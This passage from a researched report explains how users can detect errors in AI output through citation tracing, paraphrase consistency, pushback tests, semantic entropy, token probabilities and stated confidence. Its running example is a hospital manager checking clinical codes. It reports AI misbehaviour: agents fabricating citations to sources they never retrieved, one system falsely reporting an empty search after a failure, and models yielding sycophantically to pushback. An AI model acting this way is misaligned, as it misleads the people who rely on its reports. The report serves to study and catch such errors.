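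The larger estimate also has weaknesses. The excess would include anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as databases falling behind on new publications, and the last four months of 2025 are a projection. But Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, which would let some fakes through. They also found more unmatched references in the fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. Their figure is probably closer to the true scale, and the Lancet count is best treated as a minimum.

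Neither audit measures how often users see fabricated references in a model's output, because authors could remove them before publishing. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. The researchers also followed bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

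### Checking citations against the agent's own searches

An agent that searches for its sources leaves a record of what it found, which allows a stricter check of its citations. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 incidents from four agent systems that the researchers' group built for climate and environmental research. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 DOIs that an agent cited had not appeared in any of its search results. Some contained formatting errors that the researchers attribute to the model's memory of its training text. Their software now compares every citation with the sources the agent retrieved and treats any citation without a match as a reason to stop. The researchers collected these incidents to illustrate kinds of failure and warn against inferring any rate from them.

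This rule rejects some real references. A model can recall a genuine DOI from training, but if the agent never retrieved the article, nothing in the session connects the article to the claim. Presenting the article as a source the agent found is still fabrication. The agent can easily fix this by retrieving the article. Someone who can read the log can apply the rule without knowing any climate science, and a program can apply it to every citation.

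A match in the log shows only that the source turned up in a search. The agent may have seen no more than the title and a few lines of text. Walters and colleagues found that Luna answered 53.6% of the questions it searched for without opening any pages. Luna also opened only 19% of the pages it cited in the research reports examined in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). A log that separates opened pages from search results would help a reader decide which citations to check first.

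### Real pages that do not support the claim

Web search reduces the problem of invented sources but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that eight models with web search fabricated 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. The rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, although one of them, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now old. It is much more common for a cited source to exist but not support the claim, though the rate depends on what counts as a lack of support.

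Walters and colleagues used the narrowest definition of a failed citation, counting only cited pages that contradicted the answer. They tested facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When they gave seven model set-ups the same search results, between 1.0% and 9.4% of answers had such a citation. Seo and colleagues also counted pages that didn't contain the claim or that the model had distorted. They put 11,200 questions from 28 online expert communities to ten models and compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages behind them. Of these citations, 30.6% failed, ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. An older model, GPT-4o mini, graded the citations, but it agreed well with human raters on samples.

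*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined citations in long research reports by leading commercial models. At least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the number of searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may understate support, because the study applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. The study also used only the first 5,000 characters of each page to judge relevance, and if it did the same for support, it would have missed evidence further down.

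Singha Roy and colleagues checked the main conclusions of each report against all the documents it cited. A conclusion failed if it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole, for example because it left out conflicting results. Every system failed on at least 22% of conclusions in every set of questions. The failure rate was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Other models did the grading here too. A reader who checked only the sentence next to each citation would miss many of these failures, because part of the evidence may support the claim well.

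A source that contradicts a claim is a stronger signal that the claim is false than a source that fails to support it. When Walters and colleagues asked for an answer with a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers (a true-positive rate of 82%) but only 6 of 694 current ones (a false-positive rate of 0.9%). The first rate rests on few cases, however, and the questions were chosen to elicit outdated answers. In an example of missing support from Seo and colleagues, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but their citations differed in quality. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all of those citations supported the claims. Models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

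Unsupported citations are also too common to justify escalating every output that contains one. Only 13.1% of the citations from the Claude Sonnet model that Seo and colleagues tested failed to support their claims, but the model gave almost 13 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one unsupported citation. The signal is more useful when a user applies it to the individual claims that matter.

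### When an untraceable claim needs a specialist

One objection to relying on this signal is that many true claims are hard to trace. Some rest on knowledge that researchers never publish, such as, in Kuznetsov and colleagues' examples, which climate datasets can validly be compared and which versions of a simulation have known defects. A model can also state something correct without a source. One of the group's agents wrote that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast, which was roughly right, although the figure wasn't in its data. A search can also fail for technical reasons. When a component in one of the group's systems broke, the system reported that it had found no relevant documents, as if it had searched properly.

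When a claim cannot be traced to a source, the next step therefore depends on whether the decision relies on the claim and on what kind of knowledge would show whether it is true.

If the conclusion holds without the claim, the user can remove the claim. Scientists disagree about a similar question, whether journals should retract papers with fabricated references. Two former journal editors, quoted by Retraction Watch, would always retract because authors are responsible for the whole paper. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and otherwise correct it. A user who isn't trying to assign blame can follow Topaz's approach. But even an incidental fabricated reference is a good reason to check the other references in the same output, since they were probably produced the same way.

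A non-specialist can usually check whether a source exists and whether it is the one described. If the claim is a date, a quotation or the name of a chief executive, they can often check whether the source supports it too. Anyone can check a claim about the distance from a city to the coast by measuring it on a map.

A specialist is needed when a decision depends on the claim and judging it takes knowledge of the field. The manager's figure for human error is such a claim because she will judge the program against it. If she can't find the article, it would be better to ask an experienced clinical coder how often coders at her hospital get a letter wrong than to ask the model for another reference, which is the kind of request that produces fakes. The coder may know of an internal audit or could recode a sample of letters. The manager should also ask for help if the article exists but she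 can't tell whether its figure refers to letters or codes, or whether it applies to a hospital like hers. If nobody knows the error rate, she would have to decide without it or pay for a study.

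## What does it mean when the answer changes with the wording of the question?

Tracing works for claims that rest on a source, but many outputs don't. When the manager's agent assigns a code to a hip fracture, it applies coding rules to one patient's letter, and no article contains the answer. The manager can still ask again in different words and see whether the code stays the same.

The meaning of a changed answer depends on what the user changed. A paraphrase asks for the same thing in other words, so if the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. A new framing keeps the question but changes the text around it, for example by adding "You are an experienced clinical coder". This may reasonably affect the tone or level of detail, but not the code the model assigns. Pushback is a reply such as "Are you sure?" after the model has answered. If the model then changes its answer, it may be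 correcting a mistake, or it may be yielding to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following hints such as reordering the clauses or using a formal tone. Software discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and two automated checks removed those that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so chance could not explain a different answer.

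Average accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 percentage points between the original questions and the paraphrases. Individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of them, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. (A result here is "correct" or "incorrect", plus "not attempted" for the factual questions.)

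Average accuracy doesn't show how many answers change with the wording, because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, got 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording. When scored by the majority result across paraphrases, it got about 22 of those wrong and about 22 others right, so its accuracy was 16.9% both times.

Some of the instability comes from imperfect paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues required a second, stronger model to confirm that each paraphrase kept the question's meaning, the share of GSM8K questions with a changed majority result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini. It stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. For the better models, the effect on these problems was already small, and changes in meaning may explain a good part of it.

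All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and those that reasoned before answering were more stable, so current models probably change their answers less often. Newer studies only partly test this. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that larger models still fail on at least one of five paraphrases of questions they first got right, but its paraphrase generator was designed to probe for such failures. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased dilemmas, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first, and found no reliable average shift across four models. It measured choices rather than correctness, and an average could again hide changes that cancel out. No one seems to have published a comparable test of correctness on the strongest models of autumn 2026.

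### Right on one wording or right on all

Suppose a model answers four questions in three wordings each:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | right | wrong |
| Question 3 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If a model is tested on four questions in several wordings and scores 50% on each wording, a benchmark would report 50% whichever wording it used. But the model might be right on three questions (75%) in at least one wording and on only one question (25%) in all of them. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between these two figures the reliability gap. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of questions correctly in their original wording, 85.7% in at least one wording and 58.5% in all wordings.

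Faghih and colleagues interpret the highest figure as a measure of the model's knowledge, because a model is unlikely to guess a correct free-form answer. That is convincing when the answer is an obscure surname, but less so when only two or three answers are plausible. The gap also depends on how many wordings the researchers try, since each additional one can widen it by raising the 85.7% or lowering the 58.5%, but cannot narrow it.

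When rewording a question changes the answer, the disagreement is more useful as a warning than as a way to find the right answer. A user can't pick the right answer from a mixed set without already knowing it, and taking the majority doesn't help much. GPT-4.1's majority answers on TruthfulQA were right 75.1% of the time, slightly less often than its answers to the original questions.

### How much likelier is a changed answer to be wrong?

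How often a model's answers change with the wording doesn't, on its own, show what a change means. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, gave four models multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. When the questions were paraphrased, 8% to 23% of the answers changed, but no model's accuracy changed detectably. The researchers call this instability disqualifying for clinical use, where the same case has to get the same diagnosis. They don't report how often the changed answers had originally been wrong.

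If rewording the questions changes some of a model's answers but not its overall accuracy, roughly half or more of the changed answers were wrong originally. This is because as many answers must go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and any other changes are from one wrong answer to another. For a model that is right three times out of four, that is at least double the 25% error rate across all its answers.

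The minimum share of changed answers that were wrong at first is lower if the new wording makes the model less accurate. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one type of change to the prompt altered about 19.5% of GPT-4.1-Nano's answers and lowered its accuracy by 8 points. By the same arithmetic, as few as 29% of the altered answers may have been wrong at first.

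Faghih and colleagues report how often the results split both when the original answer was right and when it wasn't. The last two rows below follow from their figures by Bayes' rule. "Not right" includes questions the model declined to answer.

| | GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1-Mini on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer not right (base rate) | 23.7% | 84.3% |
| Results split when it was not right (true-positive rate) | 54.2% | 22.6% |
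| Results split when it was right (false-positive rate) | 22.7% | 44.2% |
| Chance it was not right, given a split | 43% | 73% |
| Chance it was not right, given no split | 16% | 88% |

On TruthfulQA, an answer is nearly three times as likely to be wrong when the results split across wordings, though more than half of the flagged answers are still right. On SimpleQA, answers with a split are less likely to be wrong, probably because the study counts a split only when some answers are graded correct and others incorrect. If GPT-4.1-Mini names a different wrong person for each wording, every answer is graded "incorrect" and the set counts as consistent, even though a user comparing the names would notice the disagreement.

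*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared the answers themselves, and the signal worked much better on SimpleQA. Averaged over 16 models, consistency under paraphrase separated right from wrong SimpleQA answers with an AUROC of 0.77. It reached 0.84 on arithmetic word problems, 0.83 on long factual texts and 0.78 on code, but only 0.63 on common-sense questions and 0.55 on high-school statistics. The models got many of the statistics questions wrong in the same way every time, and rewording a question does not expose that kind of error. Repeating the identical question, which the next section covers, gave slightly higher values.

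Consistency also doesn't show that the model used the right evidence. SlideChat, the most stable model in the pathology study, answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built on got 43.5% without the slide, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference of about 31 points to patterns in SlideChat's training data. Getting the same answer to five paraphrases therefore wouldn't give a pathologist reason to think the model had used the slide.

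### Changing the frame around the question

Even SlideChat changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied. Adding one line that assigned a persona significantly shifted the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-VL. If the code for a hip fracture depends on whether the prompt mentions an experienced coder, the manager has reason to doubt both codes and no reason to prefer the one from the "expert" prompt.

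Adding an irrelevant sentence before a question can work better than paraphrasing the question. Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence on a related topic before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a problem about visitor numbers at a palace. They compared the answers with and without it. The AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.92 and was higher than for paraphrases on all six benchmarks. The question itself stays the same, so its meaning is less likely to change. However, Wu and colleagues were testing their own method, and they collected 30 answers for each condition, far more than most users would.

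The added text must not contain a possible answer. In one experiment in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer that appeared once in the prompt, attributed to no one, swayed the model in 91.6% of cases. The same study found that models usually assigned a very high probability, 0.92 on average, to the wrong answer they had switched to. A manager who writes "I think this is code X, but check" is therefore testing the model's response to a suggestion as well as its knowledge of coding.

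### Pushing back

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, was right on 66% of the first set of questions. With room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, that is about 9 right answers abandoned and 15 wrong ones corrected, so at least 62% of the changed answers had been wrong at first, compared with 34% of all its first answers. When Lee limited the replies to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), this minimum fell to 43%, because the model corrected far fewer mistakes.

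Whether to accept the second answer is a separate question. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Pushback therefore improves accuracy only when a is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B on these questions. Challenging a model puts more right answers at risk when the model is already good at the task.

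Other experiments had worse results. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gave up 42% to 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% to 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that models challenged without an argument abandon right answers but don't correct wrong ones. Differences in how much the models could reason before answering again may explain part of the conflict with Lee's results.

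How much pushback changes a frontier model's answer depends heavily on the model and on what the user writes. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, mostly on moral dilemmas, where they measured whether the verdict changed rather than whether it was correct. When the user stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback. A mild challenge that didn't propose a verdict added only 5 points. For most of the models, the effects were about 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's own repeated answers were divided, which suggests that pushback reveals uncertainty. But pushback didn't sway Opus 5 even on those dilemmas, so a model that keeps its answer may still be unsure.

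Giving the model an argument makes the test worse. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged right answers with a coherent case for a wrong option. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode off, dropped 23.4% of its right answers, and the least stable model dropped 97.3%. These are false-positive rates. The study challenged only right answers, so it has no matching true-positive rates. If the user supplies real evidence, such as a coding rule the model overlooked, the model should change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes such corrections from yielding to a user who offers nothing new.

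A paraphrase in a new conversation is usually the better test, because it gives the model no social reason to change its answer.

### When the question is ambiguous

Conflicting answers can come from an ambiguous question rather than an unreliable model. If the manager asks how often human coders make mistakes, the model might answer "one in eight" to one wording and "41%" to another. Both could be right, because her question doesn't specify what to count. The first could refer to codes and the second to whole letters, as with the figure in her report.

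She can look for different assumptions in the answers, write the intended one into the question and ask again. If the answers now agree, the ambiguity probably caused the difference. If she can't tell which reading is appropriate, a clinical coder can decide that much more quickly than they could check the whole report.

### How to run the test

The manager should test one decision at a time, such as the code for a particular fracture, because two long reports will almost always differ somewhere. She should keep the discharge letter the same and reword only the instruction. "Which codes apply to this letter?" and "What is the main code for this letter?" look similar, but the first asks for every code that applies and the second asks for only one. Under the annotation guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a reworded claim has changed meaning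 if any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. For questions, she can check whether any answer would be correct for one version and wrong for the other.

A model can write the paraphrases, preferably in a separate conversation and with an instruction not to answer, as in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Asking it to paraphrase and answer at the same time can produce more wrong answers. When Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Each paraphrase also needs a new conversation, since Huang and Zhang found that models tend to stick to an answer already in the conversation.

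None of these studies establishes the best number of paraphrases. Using more catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose each paraphrase independently changes 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Three paraphrases would then flag 66% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, while eight would flag 94% and 34%. Three is a reasonable start for routine work, and a user who can accept more false alarms can add a few when a mistake would be serious.

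If the answers conflict in substance and the question is clear, the manager should first try any quick check, such as looking up a date or rerunning a calculation. If the decision depends on the answer and she can't check it herself, she should send the coder the original letter, all the wordings and all the answers. Sending only the majority answer would hide the disagreement that made her ask. One odd answer out of four is weaker evidence than an even split, but it can still justify asking the coder about a high-stakes decision. If all the answers agree, she has no new reason to escalate, but any reason she already had still applies. Even among the TruthfulQA questions on which GPT-4.1's results never split, about one in six original answers was not right.

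## Can repeated sampling or the model's own confidence reveal an error?

Asking exactly the same question several times is a simpler test than rewording it. Chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. The answers tend to agree when the model strongly favours one and vary when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it was asked for Kalai's birthday.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

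Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. Counting different wordings as different answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024.

To calculate it, a user or a program first samples several answers to the same question, often ten. The next step is to group the answers by meaning, so that "twelve" and "there are 12" go together. Finally, the user works out the share of answers in each group, pₖ, and computes

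SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the hospital manager asks ten times for the main code for a hip fracture, each time in a new conversation. Six answers give code A, three give code B and one gives code C. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten different codes would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

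If all ten answers give code A, they form one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is zero. It would be zero even if code A were wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the letter or the coding rules.

Agreement in a small sample can also be due to chance. A model that gives code A 90% of the time will give it three times in a row in 73% of cases, and ten times in a row in 35%.

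### How well semantic entropy finds errors

Wu and colleagues found that repeating a question separated right from wrong answers slightly better than paraphrasing it, which had reached an AUROC of 0.77 on short factual questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from a newer test of four models on seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question. On the dataset of ambiguous trivia questions, 39% of the questions that led to hallucinations produced answers that were all grouped as having the same meaning. For summaries of financial texts, the figure was 99%. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, just as it is when the model answers correctly every time.

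The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models. The last two columns show alternative scores explained below.

| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous trivia | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions combining several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
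| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several datasets it was no better than guessing. The samples are small, with 30 sets of questions on long documents and 154 to 200 examples in each of the other datasets. GPT-4.1 also classified the answers as hallucinated or not, which adds some noise.

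Part of the failure seems to come from the grouping step. Pawar and colleagues used software that converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists are similar enough. Such software can produce nearly identical lists for two cheque amounts that differ by one digit. The graded version uses the similarities directly instead of sorting answers into groups, and it did far better on cheques and financial summaries, so the repeated answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. But the graded version isn't dependable, since it scored only 0.47 on financial summaries for GPT-4.1-mini. The manager can avoid the problem by comparing billing codes character by character.

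Disagreement can also be a false alarm. One of the trivia questions asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

Making the sampling more random doesn't reliably improve error detection. When the temperature, which controls this randomness, was raised from 0.5 to 1.2, the score of a detector that included semantic entropy rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions combining several facts but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous trivia.

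### Token probabilities

Some companies let programmers see the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote an answer. These probabilities can reveal uncertainty that isn't apparent in the finished text, and may do so without repeated sampling.

Suppose a model reads the amount on a cheque as 4750. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to three of the digits but only 0.55 to the 7, which could also be a 1. The geometric mean over the four digits is 0.85, which looks fairly safe, but the lowest probability, 0.55, shows which digit somebody should check. In a long answer, one doubtful figure can lower the average even less.

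The token score in the table normally combines how evenly the model divides its probability among the most likely tokens with how much its average confidence varies between repeated answers. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate for each token, so its score came entirely from the variation between repeats. That score still beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets.

The token score also caught some errors that the model repeated in every sample. Among questions whose answers all fell into one group, the median token score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations scored below the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from a useless signal. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and assigns every token a high probability, both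 methods miss the error.

A token probability also measures how likely a wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true. A model may split probability between two phrasings of a correct answer. In reading comprehension, answer length was often the most informative feature. Pawar and colleagues suspect that this is due to the test's format, in which correct answers are short.

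Both kinds of signal did better on mathematics in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), which used them to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve a problem. The scores are macro F1, which averages performance over solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75 and the lowest token probability in one answer 0.76. However, a problem counted as solvable if any of five attempts was right, so these scores don't show how well the signals identify a particular wrong answer.

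An organisation with labelled examples can train a classifier on both kinds of signal. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, such a classifier was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. The hospital could train one on letters that a clinical coder has already coded, if its supplier provides token probabilities. Ordinary chat windows usually don't show them.

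### Why a model repeats the same mistake

A stable error is a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The simplest cause is that the model learned something false or outdated. If a coding rule changed after training, the model may give the old code ten times out of ten.

Models also make stable errors when they have the right information. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2024 finding that changing the surrounding text can make small open models give wrong answers about some facts they know. They also measured the models' certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the cut-off for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors still counted as certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure.

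Many of these certain errors recur when the prompt is reworded as well as when it is repeated, so noise from an imperfect cut-off does not seem to explain them. Such noise should affect different questions each time the prompt changes. With certainty measured by token probability on one of the datasets, however, the sets of certain errors from two prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

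Post-training may make models more confident in their errors. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its errors. In the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters, so these percentages may not hold for leading models.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model would ignore what it knows. In their example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Training text often connects short distances with walking, and this association can outweigh the less common one between a car wash and bringing a car.

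In their mathematical account, the odds of the model giving the shortcut answer rather than the correct one are at least roughly the ratio of how often the two associations occur in training. If the shortcut is 99 times as common, the model gives the wrong answer at least 99% of the time, and ten repeats will all be wrong in about 90% of cases. This relies on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations. The researchers also couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so the account remains a plausible hypothesis.

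Their experiments do show that a model can know the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. They wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and ask which of two similar people it is, with one decisive fact ruling out the wrong person. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until the last detail, which is that the scientist never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort got 10.3% of the questions wrong. In 53% of those cases, it correctly answered separate questions about whether the decisive fact applied to each person. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer of them when the wrong person was the more famous one.

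Semantic entropy was almost useless on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.53 for a small Llama model. A program that compared the same answers with profiles of both scientists reached 0.99. GPT-5.2 made no errors when the profiles were in the prompt. For stable errors, outside evidence is therefore much more useful than additional answers.

The manager could give the agent the relevant pages of the coding manual. She could also ask separately which part of the bone the letter says is broken and which part code A covers, then check that the answers are consistent. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of check, though they haven't tested it.

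### Confidence stated in words

A user who can't see token probabilities can simply ask the model how sure it is. The usual way to judge the replies is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

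*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of OpenAI's current flagship, gave 118 of its 123 answers with 90% to 100% confidence in the condition with buried evidence. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. Of the five answers with lower confidence, one was right. The model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers in each confidence range, was about 0.19. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was only mildly overconfident in the same condition, and its confidence varied more.

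Four of the five answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave with confidence below 90% were wrong, so low confidence looks like a good reason to escalate to a specialist. But about 22 wrong answers had confidence of 90% or higher, so high confidence from this model offers hardly any reassurance. Escalating everything below 90% would have caught only 4 of about 26 errors, a true-positive rate of 15%, with one false alarm among 97 correct answers.

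Most of the models tested on proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also greatly overestimated their reliability when they were confident. The main exception was GPT-5.2, with a calibration error of 0.008 at its highest confidence level. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a small error at that level, 0.05. Average calibration errors were 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and larger for the other models.

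ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than honest random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

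The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a low value could mean only that a model knows a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so its actual score of 0.103 means that its confidence helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The test may have made this easier than usual, since a quarter of the questions were about things no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

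The scientist questions give a less flattering picture, because there the model has a tempting wrong answer. Hu and colleagues compared the average confidence that models stated for right and wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning effort | 2.5% | 97.4 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 6.2% | 88.1 | 74.2 |
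| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 10.3% | 91.1 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 84.9 | 84.9 |

GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 90.1% across all its answers, and it was right 89.7% of the time. It was almost perfectly calibrated on average, but its typical wrong answer still came with 81% confidence. DeepSeek's confidence gave no visible indication of which answers were wrong.

A model's stated confidence is most useful for ranking its outputs on one kind of task, after someone has compared its past confidence scores with the results. If a cut-off worked for one model, the manager shouldn't apply it to another.

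### Does grading teach models to guess?

A model could say "I don't know" instead of stating 60% confidence but, as Kalai and colleagues argue, the usual tests reward guessing instead.

A grader can remove this incentive to guess by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses c points and a right one earns 1, a model with a probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)c points on average. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

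There is decent evidence that incentives affect how well models judge their own ability. Yang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for correctly predicting whether it could solve a problem, and its macro F1 on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80 without any loss of solving ability. The models in *ConfidenceBench* usually stated about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, so they can report that they are guessing when the question format prompts them to. Reasoning training may have the opposite effect, since it made models worse at abstaining in earlier work cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

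One objection to better grading is that it can't remove errors the model makes with high confidence. With a 75% confidence threshold, GPT-5.2 would probably still have given many of its wrong answers about scientists, because its average confidence in them was 81%. Asking a model to be cautious can also fail, as when DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday despite such an instruction.

Abstaining would also have thrown away some correct answers, because models were right on the unknowable questions considerably more often than the 25% they stated. Abstaining would be a poor choice when the user can easily check a guess, but a good one when the guess goes straight onto a hospital bill.

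These replies point to limits on what new grading could achieve, but they don't refute the argument that current grading encourages guessing. A user who gets an "I don't know" has good reason to look elsewhere, as long as it expresses uncertainty. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals to quote a word from a book were about copyright rather than uncertainty.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, two models that both knew the answers mostly failed on different questions. The overlap between their sets of errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. If the errors were independent, the overlap would be at most about 0.075 at the study's error rates. The models therefore failed together more often than chance would predict, but a second opinion would still have exposed most of these errors.

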